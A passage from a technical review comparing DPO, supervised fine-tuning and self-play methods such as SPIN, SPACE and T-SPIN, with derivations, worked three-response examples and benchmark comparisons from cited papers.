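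$$\sigma(-m_\theta)=\frac12-\frac{m_\theta}{4}+\frac{m_\theta^3}{48}-\dots$$

Take the constant ½ first. It pushes the demonstrations up and the policy's own responses down by equal amounts, but the downward part averages to zero:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

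If the gradient of each response's log-probability is weighted by the probability the model assigns to that response, the weighted gradients sum to zero because the probabilities must sum to one. The remaining term is $\beta/2$ times the SFT gradient.

The next term, $-m_\theta/4$, multiplies a difference of implicit rewards by a difference of gradients. Of the four resulting products, the one that pairs the chosen response's reward with the rejected response's gradient averages to zero for the same reason as before. The other three give

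$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}\approx-\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_w}\!\left[\left(\frac12-\frac{\hat r_\theta(y)-\bar r}{4}\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]+\frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses. Pan and colleagues write the bracket as ½ plus an error of order $\beta$. Dropping the error leaves the gradient of the SFT loss plus a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta/2$, all multiplied by $\beta/2$.

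The dropped error differs for each demonstration, so it reweights the examples, giving less weight to those whose probability has already risen most relative to the reference model. It is also of the same order in $\beta$ as the KL penalty, so there is no strict reason to keep the penalty and drop the error.

The three-response example shows how much this matters. Online DPO comes to rest where the optimum formula holds with the policy itself in place of $\pi_l$. Solving for the policy gives

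$$\pi\;\propto\;\pi_w^{\,1/(1+\beta)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,\beta/(1+\beta)}.$$

With the original demonstrators and $\beta=0.1$, this is about (0.684, 0.209, 0.107), close to the SFT optimum of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) but shifted slightly towards the reference model. SFT with the KL penalty alone would give A a probability of 0.691, so about half of the shift comes from the KL penalty and the rest from the reweighting.

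With the same $\beta$ and rejected responses from the frozen reference model, the optimum gave A over 99.9%. Lowering $\beta$ thus brings DPO closer to SFT when the policy supplies the rejected responses, but takes it further away when the frozen model supplies them. This is because the frozen model's responses are rejected in the same proportions however much the policy improves. The policy's own responses come to resemble the demonstrations, and then only the small pull back to the reference model remains.

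The approximation is accurate only when margins are small, and a small $\beta$ doesn't guarantee that. At a margin of 0.5, the true weight is 0.378 and the approximation gives 0.375. At a margin of 3, the true weight is 0.047 and the approximation gives −0.25, which has the wrong sign. With $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 3 means that the log-ratios of the two responses differ by 30. A 300-token demonstration reaches this difference if training raises the log-probability of each token by an average of 0.1 and the rejected response's log-ratio stays near zero. So the result holds near the reference model but can fail later in training. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2026) used values of $\beta$ between 0.001 and 0.1 because repeated training on 128 demonstrations with long chains of reasoning made the log-ratios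 large.

Pan and colleagues tested the prediction on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trained only with SFT. For each prompt in two public datasets, a separate reward model picked the best of five responses. They trained one copy of the model further with SFT on these responses and another with online DPO, which used the same responses as the chosen ones and $\beta=0.1$. Each score is an average of three runs.

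| | Further SFT | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, trained on UltraFeedback | 35.8 | 37.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2, trained on Open Assistant 2 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| TruthfulQA, trained on UltraFeedback | 57.1 | 58.0 |
| TruthfulQA, trained on Open Assistant 2 | 46.9 | 47.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), trained on UltraFeedback | 79.5 | 79.7 |
| GSM8K, trained on Open Assistant 2 | 78.7 | 78.6 |

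The model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2 before this training, so both methods changed it a lot and by similar amounts. The two methods differed by at most 0.4 points on two other benchmarks, MMLU and IFEval. Pan and colleagues describe the results as nearly identical and as strong support for the theorem.

The benchmark results provide weaker support than that. Online DPO scored higher in nine of the ten comparisons, which hints at a small real advantage, although the paper doesn't report the spread across runs. More importantly, ordinary DPO, trained on the same chosen responses from UltraFeedback but with fixed rejected responses, scored between 33.6 and 36.5 on AlpacaEval 2. The theorem does not cover that case, so similar benchmark scores can't show that the gradients were similar. A much better test would compare the gradients, or the probabilities that the two trained models assign to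 the same responses.

For models that take images as well as text, however, *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision* (2024) reports that further SFT did much worse than DPO on the same dataset. The chosen responses were reference answers, and the rejected ones were the model's own. The paper attributes the difference to the information in the rejected responses, which SFT does not use. If the developers collected those responses once, before training, this result is compatible with the earlier one, because DPO's optimum is far from SFT's when the source of the rejected responses is frozen and $\beta$ is small.

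### The same loss

A preference pair records that one response beat one other. Suppose that a demonstration records something much stronger, namely that its response beat every other possible response at once. The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to such choices. It gives response $y$ the following chance of coming first among $K$ responses:

$$P(y\text{ first})=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r(y_j)}}.$$

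Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO works for this model as well, because the constant $Z(x)$ again cancels when log-ratios replace rewards. If the $K$ responses are all the responses there are, the chance becomes

$$P(y\text{ first})=\frac{\big(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)^{\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\big(\pi_\theta(y')/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\big)^{\beta}}.$$

When $\beta=1$ and the reference model is uniform, giving every response the same probability, the reference probabilities cancel. The denominator becomes the sum of all the policy's probabilities, which is one, leaving only $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The negative log-likelihood of the demonstration is then $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is the SFT loss, so the gradient and the optimum are the same too.

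Similar but less complete reasoning appears elsewhere. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) notes that a policy that matches Plackett–Luce preferences gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. *Bridging VLMs and Embodied Intelligence with Deliberate Practice Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) places SFT and learning from rankings under one likelihood objective. But it assumes that the likelihood of a demonstration is the policy's probability of it, which needs to be derived. The derivation shows that this assumption requires $\beta=1$, a uniform reference model and a comparison with every possible response.

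There is one case in which ordinary pairs are enough. If a prompt has only two possible responses, such as "yes" and "no", a pair already contains all of them. With $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference model, the DPO loss is then

$$-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big)=-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_w)+\pi_\theta(y_l)}=-\log\pi_\theta(y_w).$$

When "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, learning to prefer "yes" to "no" is the same as learning to say "yes", because their probabilities sum to one. With a third possible answer, those two probabilities can sum to less than one, so the policy can lower the DPO loss without making "yes" likely.

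Relaxing either of the other conditions changes the optimum. Suppose demonstrators give A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and each demonstration counts as a win over both alternatives. With a uniform reference model and $\beta=0.5$, the optimum is about (0.907, 0.074, 0.019). With $\beta=1$ and the usual reference model of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), it is about (0.814, 0.140, 0.047). The second optimum multiplies the demonstrators' probabilities by the reference model's and normalises the result, although the demonstrations already show how often each answer is appropriate.

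A uniform reference model is useless for text, since it would give gibberish the same probability as sentences. There is a way around this in principle. Instead of comparing the demonstration with every possible response, compare it with many responses sampled from an ordinary reference model. The average of $\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ over such samples is one, so with $K$ samples and $\beta=1$ the denominator is close to $K$ when $K$ is large. The loss is then approximately

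$$-\log\pi_\theta(y)+\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)+\log K,$$

and only the first term depends on the policy. This explains why $\beta=1$ and samples from the reference model also turned up as the conditions for a shared optimum with pairs. One competitor per demonstration is enough to make the optimum agree, while making the loss agree takes a great many. For long responses the number would be astronomical once the policy has moved, because the ratio is close to zero for nearly all samples and enormous for a few.

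### Two partial cases

Suppose that the implicit reward of the rejected response is a constant, $c$. The loss for a pair is then $-\log\sigma(\hat r_\theta(y_w)-c)$, and its gradient is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(c-\hat r_\theta(y_w)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

This is SFT with a weight on each example. The weight shrinks as the probability of the demonstration rises above its value under the reference model, so training concentrates on demonstrations that the model has been slower to learn. When a prompt has several good responses, the weighting also changes the final policy. In the three-response example, with $\beta=1$ and $c=0$, training converges to about (0.64, 0.23, 0.13) instead of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), because A's probability has risen, which lowers its weight.

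Yan and colleagues use this split to interpret online DPO. The chosen half of the gradient is weighted SFT. The rejected half has the form of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method that raises or lowers the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. Here the reward is $-\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)$, which is always negative. A reward that is the same for every sample has no effect on average, by the cancellation that Pan and colleagues rely on, so only differences between the rewards matter. The reward is most negative for responses whose probability has risen most, so on average the rejected half holds the policy near the reference model. In practice, with a few samples per prompt, the cancellation is incomplete and the rejected half also adds noise.

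The other partial case is the limit in which $\beta$ approaches zero while the policy stays where it is. The margin is then small, and

$$-\log\sigma(m_\theta)\approx\log2-\frac{m_\theta}{2}=\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]+\text{constant}.$$

The bracket is the SFT loss on the chosen response minus the SFT loss on the rejected one. *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision* describes this subtraction as the core of DPO. The description is accurate for the gradient of a single pair at any $\beta$, apart from the pair's weight, but it is accurate for the loss only while margins are near zero. Continuing to minimise the difference would eventually push margins out of that range, because the difference has no minimum.

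### Where the conditions fail in practice

The value of $\beta$ is the most common obstacle. Pan and colleagues put typical values between 0.03 and 0.1. With a frozen source of rejected responses, the optimum formula then raises $\pi_w/\pi_l$ to a power between 10 and 33, which turns small differences between the two sources into near-certainties. Real runs usually stop well short of this optimum. Kim and colleagues note that limited model capacity and imperfect optimisation often prevent DPO from reaching it, and Pan and colleagues trained for only two epochs. The formula therefore predicts the direction of DPO training better than it predicts the final model.

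Often a developer samples both responses in a pair from the same model, and a rater labels the better one. Whether a response is chosen then depends on the response it is compared with, so the chosen and rejected responses are not independent and the optimum formula with $\pi_w/\pi_l$ no longer applies.

Suppose that both responses come from the reference model in the three-response example and that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The chosen responses then have the distribution (0.645, 0.258, 0.096), which is the target policy for SFT on them. The target policy for DPO with $\beta=1$ is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r}/Z$, which is (0.784, 0.173, 0.042). The independent-draw formula, applied to the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, gives (0.758, 0.189, 0.053), which matches neither. So setting $\beta=1$ does not make the two methods agree on ordinary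 labelled pairs.

The gap arises because SFT on the winners of pairs sampled from the source model can at most double any response's probability. The probability that a response is the chosen one is twice its probability under the source model times its average chance of winning, which is at most 1. The DPO optimum has no such limit, and with a small $\beta$ it can multiply a rare good response's probability many times over.

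If raters don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the optimum also depends on which responses the developer sampled. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) show that DPO matches only each response's average win rate against the sampled opponents. They prove that the optimum is the same for every sampling distribution if and only if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

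For instance, suppose that A beats B in 90% of comparisons and B beats C in 90%, but A beats C in only 60%. (The Bradley–Terry model would predict almost 99%.) If nearly all sampled responses are A or C, DPO with $\beta=1$ multiplies the reference model's ratio of A to C by about 1.5. If nearly all are B, then A and C are mostly compared with B, and the factor is about 81. Collecting more comparisons with the same sampling proportions does not make the two factors converge.

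Everything so far has assumed that the model can represent the optimum. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing the probability of one response changes others. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does in that case. Among the implicit rewards that the model can express, it finds those that minimise

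$$\sum_{y,y'}n_{y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(P^*(y\succ y')\,\|\,P_\theta(y\succ y')\big),$$

where $n_{y,y'}$ is the number of comparisons between two responses, $P^*$ is the true probability of a preference and $P_\theta$ is the predicted one. Geometrically, DPO projects the true rewards onto the set of rewards that the model can express, and the comparison counts determine where the projection lands.

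Their example has three responses, here D, E and F, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can make D more likely only by making E less likely. Training starts from $\theta=0$, where all three are equally likely and the average reward is 1. Suppose almost all comparisons are between D and F. D wins 73% of them, and with $\beta=1$ the DPO loss is lowest at about $\theta=1$. The probabilities become roughly 0.67 for D, 0.09 for E and 0.24 for F. E, the best response, has lost most of its probability, and the average reward has fallen to about 0.85.

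DPO moves $\theta$ the wrong way here even though the example assumes unlimited labels from perfect Bradley–Terry raters and the starting policy gives every response a decent probability. It would have moved $\theta$ the right way if comparisons between D and E had dominated. Gopalan and colleagues contrast this with two-stage RLHF, which could not have reduced the average reward below its starting value if it had learned the rewards accurately, because it could always have kept the starting policy.

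SFT is also a projection, but it weights responses by how often demonstrators give them. The two methods therefore no longer share an optimum at $\beta=1$ when the model can't represent $\pi_w$. If demonstrators give E 90% of the time and D and F 5% each, the one-parameter model can't match them. SFT brings E to about 86.6%, while DPO with $\beta=1$ and rejected responses from the reference model brings it to about 83.8%. Both move in the right direction, and the difference is small here, but it may not be small in a language model.

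To reduce the problem, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds a trainable number to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. These numbers can absorb reward differences that the policy cannot represent, so training doesn't have to distort the policy to fit them. A penalty keeps the numbers from also absorbing what the policy could have learned. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. These gains fit the theory, but higher scores alone don't establish that misspecification had held DPO back.

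## Training when only demonstrations are available

DPO needs rejected responses, and a developer who has collected only demonstrations has none. The developer can run plain SFT, change its loss or learning rate, or sample responses from the model and treat them as rejected so that a preference loss can be used. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* that SFT already learns an implicit reward, as DPO does, and they derive changes to SFT from this claim. Their claim counters a common argument for sampling, which is that SFT merely imitates.

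### The argument that SFT learns a reward

The derivation starts from distribution matching, a standard goal in imitation learning. The policy should come close to the demonstrators' distribution $q$, while a penalty keeps it near the reference model. Wang and colleagues work token by token, but the argument is shorter for whole responses to one prompt:

$$\min_\pi\; D_f(\pi\,\|\,q)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

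Here $D_f$ is an f-divergence, which averages some convex function $f$ of the ratio $\pi(y)/q(y)$ over the demonstrators' responses. The KL divergence belongs to this family, and so does total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Any f-divergence can also be written as a maximum over functions $r(y)$:

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,q)=\max_r\Big\{-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\mathbb E_{y\sim q}\big[f^*(-r(y))\big]\Big\},\qquad f^*(t)=\max_u\{tu-f(u)\}.$$

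The function $f^*$ is the convex conjugate of $f$. The maximising $r$ is high for responses that the demonstrators give more often than the policy, so it behaves like a reward. The problem now has a minimum over policies outside a maximum over rewards. Swapping the two gives

$$-\min_r\Big\{\mathbb E_{y\sim q}\big[f^*(-r(y))\big]+\max_\pi\big(\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\Big\}.$$

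The inner maximum is the KL-penalised goal of RLHF and DPO. Its solution is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$ and its value is $\beta\log Z$. The reward is therefore $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z$, as in the derivation of DPO. Wang and colleagues then choose total variation and take its conjugate to be $f^*(t)=t$. The two $\beta\log Z$ terms cancel, and the quantity to minimise is

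$$-\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim q}[\log\pi(y)]+\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim q}[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)],$$

which is $\beta$ times the SFT loss plus a constant.

The weak step in the proof by Wang and colleagues is the conjugate. For total variation, $f^*(t)=t$ holds only for $t$ between −½ and ½, so the reward has to stay in that range. Wang and colleagues include a restriction of this kind at first but drop it before reaching the SFT loss. With the restriction, the log-ratios of any two responses can differ by at most $1/\beta$, which is 10 when $\beta=0.1$. Log-ratios of long responses easily differ by more.

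The restriction changes the answer. In the three-response example, the reference model has probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the demonstrators have (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). With $\beta=2$, the policy that minimises total variation plus the KL penalty is about (0.62, 0.23, 0.15), a compromise between the two. SFT goes all the way to (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) whatever the value of $\beta$. (With $\beta=0.5$, the restriction has no effect here and the two answers agree.)

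Without the restriction, $r$ can magnify any difference between $\pi$ and $q$ without limit, so the supposed divergence is infinite unless the two are equal. The KL penalty then has no effect. It disappears from the SFT loss because the restriction was dropped, though Wang and colleagues treat its absence as a flaw in SFT.

The token-level version by Wang and colleagues also contains value terms, which stand for the expected future reward from a given point in the response. They treat the remaining value term in the SFT loss as a constant. This is harmless for SFT because the value at the start cancels and the value at the end of a response is zero. With other divergences the starting value no longer cancels, and the published losses for two of them omit a term that the derivation would keep. Wang and colleagues estimate values from the logits, as the log of the sum of their exponentials.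 But adding 5 to every logit at a position raises this estimate by 5 without changing any of the model's probabilities, so the policy alone can't determine the estimate.

Other derivations reach the same result more cleanly. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) obtains the SFT loss from the KL divergence between demonstrated and generated responses, without using total variation. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) show that inverse Q-learning, a method that infers rewards from demonstrations, reduces to SFT when it does not penalise large rewards.

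### What the claim is worth

Every policy, even one trained on random text, is optimal for its own implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The fact that a policy trained with SFT is optimal for this reward therefore doesn't show that SFT discovers what the demonstrators were aiming for.

Suppose the demonstrators give responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. With $\beta=1$, the implicit rewards after ideal SFT are 0, −0.41 and 0.41. C has the highest reward, although A is the most common demonstration, because the reward measures how much SFT raised or lowered each response's probability relative to the reference model.

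Li and colleagues have some evidence that such a reward is useful. They score each token by its log-probability under the finished SFT model minus its log-probability under a checkpoint from halfway through training. In one example, a worker earns 1.2 times the normal hourly rate for overtime, and the researchers changed a correct solution to multiply by 2.2 instead. The wrong digit received a low score, while most of the other tokens' scores barely changed.

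They then used these scores as rewards for reinforcement learning on four pretrained models, with the same 100,000 prompts as for SFT. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o preferred the resulting models' responses to the SFT models' in 57% to 67% of comparisons. This fell to 45% to 51% when the reward was the SFT model's log-probability alone, because that reward favours short responses.

The gain could occur even if the scores don't capture the demonstrators' aims. With a KL penalty, the best policy for this reward is the SFT model moved further in the direction it took during the second half of SFT, so the experiment may only show that going further in that direction helps. Li and colleagues also prove that the error in the reward is no larger than a multiple of the error in the policy. However, the proof requires a strongly convex penalty on the reward, and their equivalence with SFT holds only without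 that penalty.

Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *UFT*, reach a shared implicit reward by a shorter route. They give every demonstration the maximum score of 1 and minimise the squared error

$$\big[1-\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y))\big]^2,$$

so that demonstrations and scored responses can share one loss. Their argument that this can replace SFT, which they call heuristic, is that both losses push the probability of a demonstration upwards. That is correct for a single demonstration. When demonstrators give several answers, though, the optimum differs from that of SFT, because the gradient is an SFT step with weight $2\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_\theta)\,\sigma(-\hat r_\theta)^2$, which shrinks for demonstrations that have already gained probability.

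The experiments use $\beta=0.01$, which leaves almost no difference. A demonstration whose log-probability has risen by 30 still has 83% of its starting weight. The benchmark results are also close. With 20,000 demonstrations and Mistral 7B, *UFT* reports averages of 30.1 against 29.9 for SFT on one set of six benchmarks and 64.3 against 63.2 on another. GSM8K accounts for nearly all of the larger gap. With Qwen 32B, SFT was slightly ahead on one set and slightly behind on the other. These results give little reason to switch from SFT when only demonstrations are available, though the shared loss also allows joint training with preference data.

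### A lower learning rate and other divergences

*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* derives an SFT loss in which the reference model contributes only a constant, so the loss doesn't keep the policy near its starting point. The paper proposes compensating with a lower learning rate. This doesn't change the optimum of SFT, but it leaves the model closer to where it began after a given number of steps.

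The paper also derives losses from two other divergences, for which the reference model does affect the gradient. With Pearson's $\chi^2$ divergence, if the value terms are left out, training maximises $u-u^2/4$, where $u$ is the log of the demonstration's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. This peaks at $u=2$, so training stops raising the demonstration's probability once it reaches about 7.4 times the reference model's. With the squared Hellinger distance, training maximises $u/(1+u)$, whose gradient with respect to $u$ shrinks as $u$ grows.

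The experiments used SFT on UltraChat, a dataset of about 200,000 dialogues, followed by DPO on UltraFeedback. The usual SFT learning rate was $2\times10^{-5}$, and the lower rates were $5\times10^{-6}$ for Llama-3-8B and $10^{-6}$ for Mistral-7B. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| SFT variant | Llama, SFT only | Llama, then DPO | Mistral, SFT only | Mistral, then DPO |
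|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual learning rate | 5.8 | 17.3 | 5.7 | 15.6 |
| Lower learning rate | 6.3 | 19.4 | 6.7 | 21.5 |
| Pearson loss | 5.1 | 20.1 | 6.2 | 23.1 |
| Squared Hellinger loss | 4.8 | 19.6 | 6.5 | 23.6 |

The abstract describes relative gains of up to 25% and absolute gains of up to 6 points, which come from different comparisons. The 6-point gain is Mistral's rise from 15.6 to 21.5 after DPO, a relative gain of 38%. The body of the paper connects the 25% with SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, and 6 points would be 25% of Mistral's SimPO baseline of 24.1. The lower rate did not always help SimPO. Mistral's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, fell from 22.6 to 14.9.

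Almost all of the benefit appears after DPO. A developer who has only demonstrations and will stop after SFT gains between half a point and one point from the lower learning rate, and models trained with the two alternative losses score below those trained with ordinary SFT at that rate. The comparison also isn't fully controlled, because the baselines are checkpoints that other researchers released, so the runs may differ in more than the learning rate. Still, a lower rate is worth trying if preference training will follow, since it takes almost no extra effort.

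### Self-play fine-tuning

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) supplies the missing rejected responses. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from a model that has already gone through SFT and repeat three steps, where $\pi_t$ is the model at the start of a round:

1. Sample a response from $\pi_t$ to the prompt of each demonstration.
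2. Train with the DPO loss, using the demonstration as the chosen response, the sample as the rejected one and $\pi_t$ as the reference model.
3. Use the trained model as $\pi_{t+1}$, which supplies both the samples and the reference probabilities for the next round.

Chen and colleagues describe this as a game in which the new model learns to tell demonstrations from the old model's responses. No rater compares the two, so the labels depend on the assumption that the demonstration is better.

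The method has the demonstrators' distribution as a fixed point. If $\pi_t=q$, any two responses appear equally often in either order, so the loss is lowest when every margin is zero and the model stays where it is. Otherwise, the optimum formula for rejected responses from a frozen reference model applies afresh in each round, with $\pi_t$ as that model. Taking logarithms shows what happens over several rounds:

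$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{q(y)}=\Big(1-\frac1\beta\Big)\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{q(y)}+\text{constant}.$$

$q$ is always a fixed point, but ideal rounds converge to it only if $\beta$ is above 0.5. With $\beta=1$, the policy reaches $q$ in one round. With $\beta=2$, each round halves the distance to $q$. With $\beta=0.5$, the policy overshoots $q$ by as much as it was short of it, and the next round returns it to its starting point. With an even smaller $\beta$, each ideal round ends further from $q$ than the last. Real rounds stop well short of their optimum, so they are much less likely to overshoot $q$. Chen and colleagues recommend a larger $\beta$ for stability as the model approaches the demonstrators.

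SPIN improved a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model that had already gone through SFT on UltraChat. Using 50,000 of the same demonstrations, it raised the model's average over six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16 in four rounds. (OpenAI models had written the demonstrations, although the paper refers to human data.) The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32 and the other two about one point together. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, the model's score rose from 5.94 to 6.78. Two more epochs of SFT on the full dataset added less than 1%. After two rounds, SPIN also scored higher than DPO trained from the same starting model on about 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had labelled, though the two methods used different data.

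SPIN has the same target as SFT and reuses the same demonstrations, but it still helps because the SFT model had not reached that target, and sampling from the model shows where it falls short. For a prompt asking how people in Southampton usually commute, the demonstration included a caveat about having no current data and named buses as the traditional choice, while the SFT model invented precise percentages. SFT only raises the probability of the demonstration, whereas SPIN also lowers the probability of the invented figures. After one round of SPIN, the model's answer no longer included them.

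### Problems with SPIN and attempts to fix them

Two later papers, which share a lead author, found much smaller gains from SPIN. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, ran SPIN on Mistral-7B without SFT beforehand. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, ran it on the same Zephyr model as Chen and colleagues. Each paper also proposes a replacement for SPIN, SPACE in the first and T-SPIN in the second. The scores below are averages over ten benchmarks, and the set of benchmarks differs between the papers.

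| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SPIN | 48.4 | 48.5 | 47.8 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| Mistral, SPACE | 48.4 | 50.2 | 51.5 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 52.4 |
| Zephyr, SPIN | 38.6 | 40.1 | 39.8 | 41.1 | 40.9 | 40.6 |
| Zephyr, T-SPIN | 38.6 | 39.8 | 42.6 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 43.5 |

In both papers, SPIN peaks in the third round and then declines. Both explain this by saying that when the sampled response is identical to the demonstration, the loss is constant and any policy minimises it. That is correct for a single pair of identical texts, but such pairs are very rare. When only the distributions match, most pairs still contain two different texts, each equally likely to be the chosen one. The loss then still has a clear minimum, because a margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.13 half the time and 2.13 the other half, an average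 of 1.13, compared with 0.69 at a margin of zero.

Noise seems a more likely cause. As the model improves, which text in a pair is the demonstration becomes close to random, and training for two epochs on a finite dataset can fit accidental differences between the texts. Chen and colleagues also trained each later round on samples from both the previous and current rounds. The two later papers used only the latest samples, which may have made their SPIN runs less stable.

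*SPACE* reports that the implicit reward of the demonstrations fell during SPIN training, and that the margin between demonstrations and sampled responses grew only because the reward of the sampled responses fell faster. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, nearly half of the examples had a demonstration with a higher implicit reward than the sampled response but a lower probability. DPO permits both outcomes because its loss depends only on the margin. Both are troubling for a developer whose dataset consists entirely of responses the model should learn to produce.

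SPACE deals with this by scoring each response separately. With one sample per demonstration, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)-\log\sigma\!\left(-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y')}{\pi_t(y')}\right),$$

where $y$ is the demonstration and $y'$ the sample. This is noise-contrastive estimation, an older technique that learns a distribution by training a classifier to separate real data from artificial data. If the probabilities of both responses fall together, the second term improves but the first gets worse, so the loss no longer ignores the shared change. The optimum is $q$ in every round, with no $\beta$ to tune. In the experiments, the implicit reward of the demonstrations rose.

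T-SPIN removes the reference model and adds a third response from the original model, which should rank below the current model's response. These changes raised scores but lost SPIN's theoretical guarantee. If the current model already matched the demonstrators, the term comparing demonstrations with current samples would be lowest for a policy that gave all those responses equal probability, so training would make the model match the demonstrators less closely.

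### Comparing a demonstration with many alternatives

Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models and Preference Data*, replace pairs with a comparison against every possible response. Their loss for a demonstration is

$$-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+\tau\log\sum_{y'}\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)^{1/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is a positive constant. They present the added term as a penalty on bad responses that SFT lacks. But the whole loss is $\tau$ times the Plackett–Luce loss with a uniform reference model and $\beta=1/\tau$, so at $\tau=1$ it is exactly the SFT loss. For other values, the optimum is proportional to $q^\tau$. With $\tau=0.5$, for example, demonstrators with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) produce a policy of about (0.52, 0.28, 0.20). In theory, then, the extra term makes the policy flatter or more sharply peaked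 than the demonstrators' distribution, and it doesn't single out bad responses.

The practical algorithm can't compute the sum over all possible responses, so it estimates the sum from a few responses sampled from the original model. It divides each term by the probability of sampling that response and keeps a running average for each prompt. Using samples lets training single out poor responses. In the general-purpose experiments, Guo and colleagues deliberately elicited these with prompts such as "You are an unhelpful assistant", so in practice training lowers the probability of poor responses. DFT2, a version that needs less computation, divides log-probabilities by response length and doesn't correct for sampling probability.

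When the pretrained Mistral-7B was trained on only the chosen responses in UltraFeedback, it averaged 61.8 over seven benchmarks with SFT, 62.8 with the full method and 62.6 with DFT2. SFT followed by DPO on the complete pairs reached 63.0, so sampled responses gave most of the benefit of the real rejected ones on these benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, however, DPO on the complete pairs still scored higher.

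In the same experiment, SPIN averaged only 57.8 when applied directly to the pretrained model with the same deliberately poor samples. Nearly all of its deficit against SFT came from IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, where SPIN scored 23.1 and SFT scored 49.7. A model that has not yet learned to answer in the right form needs SFT before SPIN.

### When the extra sampling pays

Sampling makes most sense when demonstrations are expensive. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, two rounds of T-SPIN on 50,000 demonstrations gave an average score of 42.6. SFT scored 40.7 with the same 50,000 and 42.0 with 200,000, so sampling with T-SPIN raised the average more than 150,000 further demonstrations did. Plain SPIN helped much less, reaching 41.1 in its best round. Most of the gains from both T-SPIN and SFT came on GSM8K and IFEval, and the starting score on IFEval was only 2.8, so some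 of the improvement may reflect the model adapting to the prompt format.

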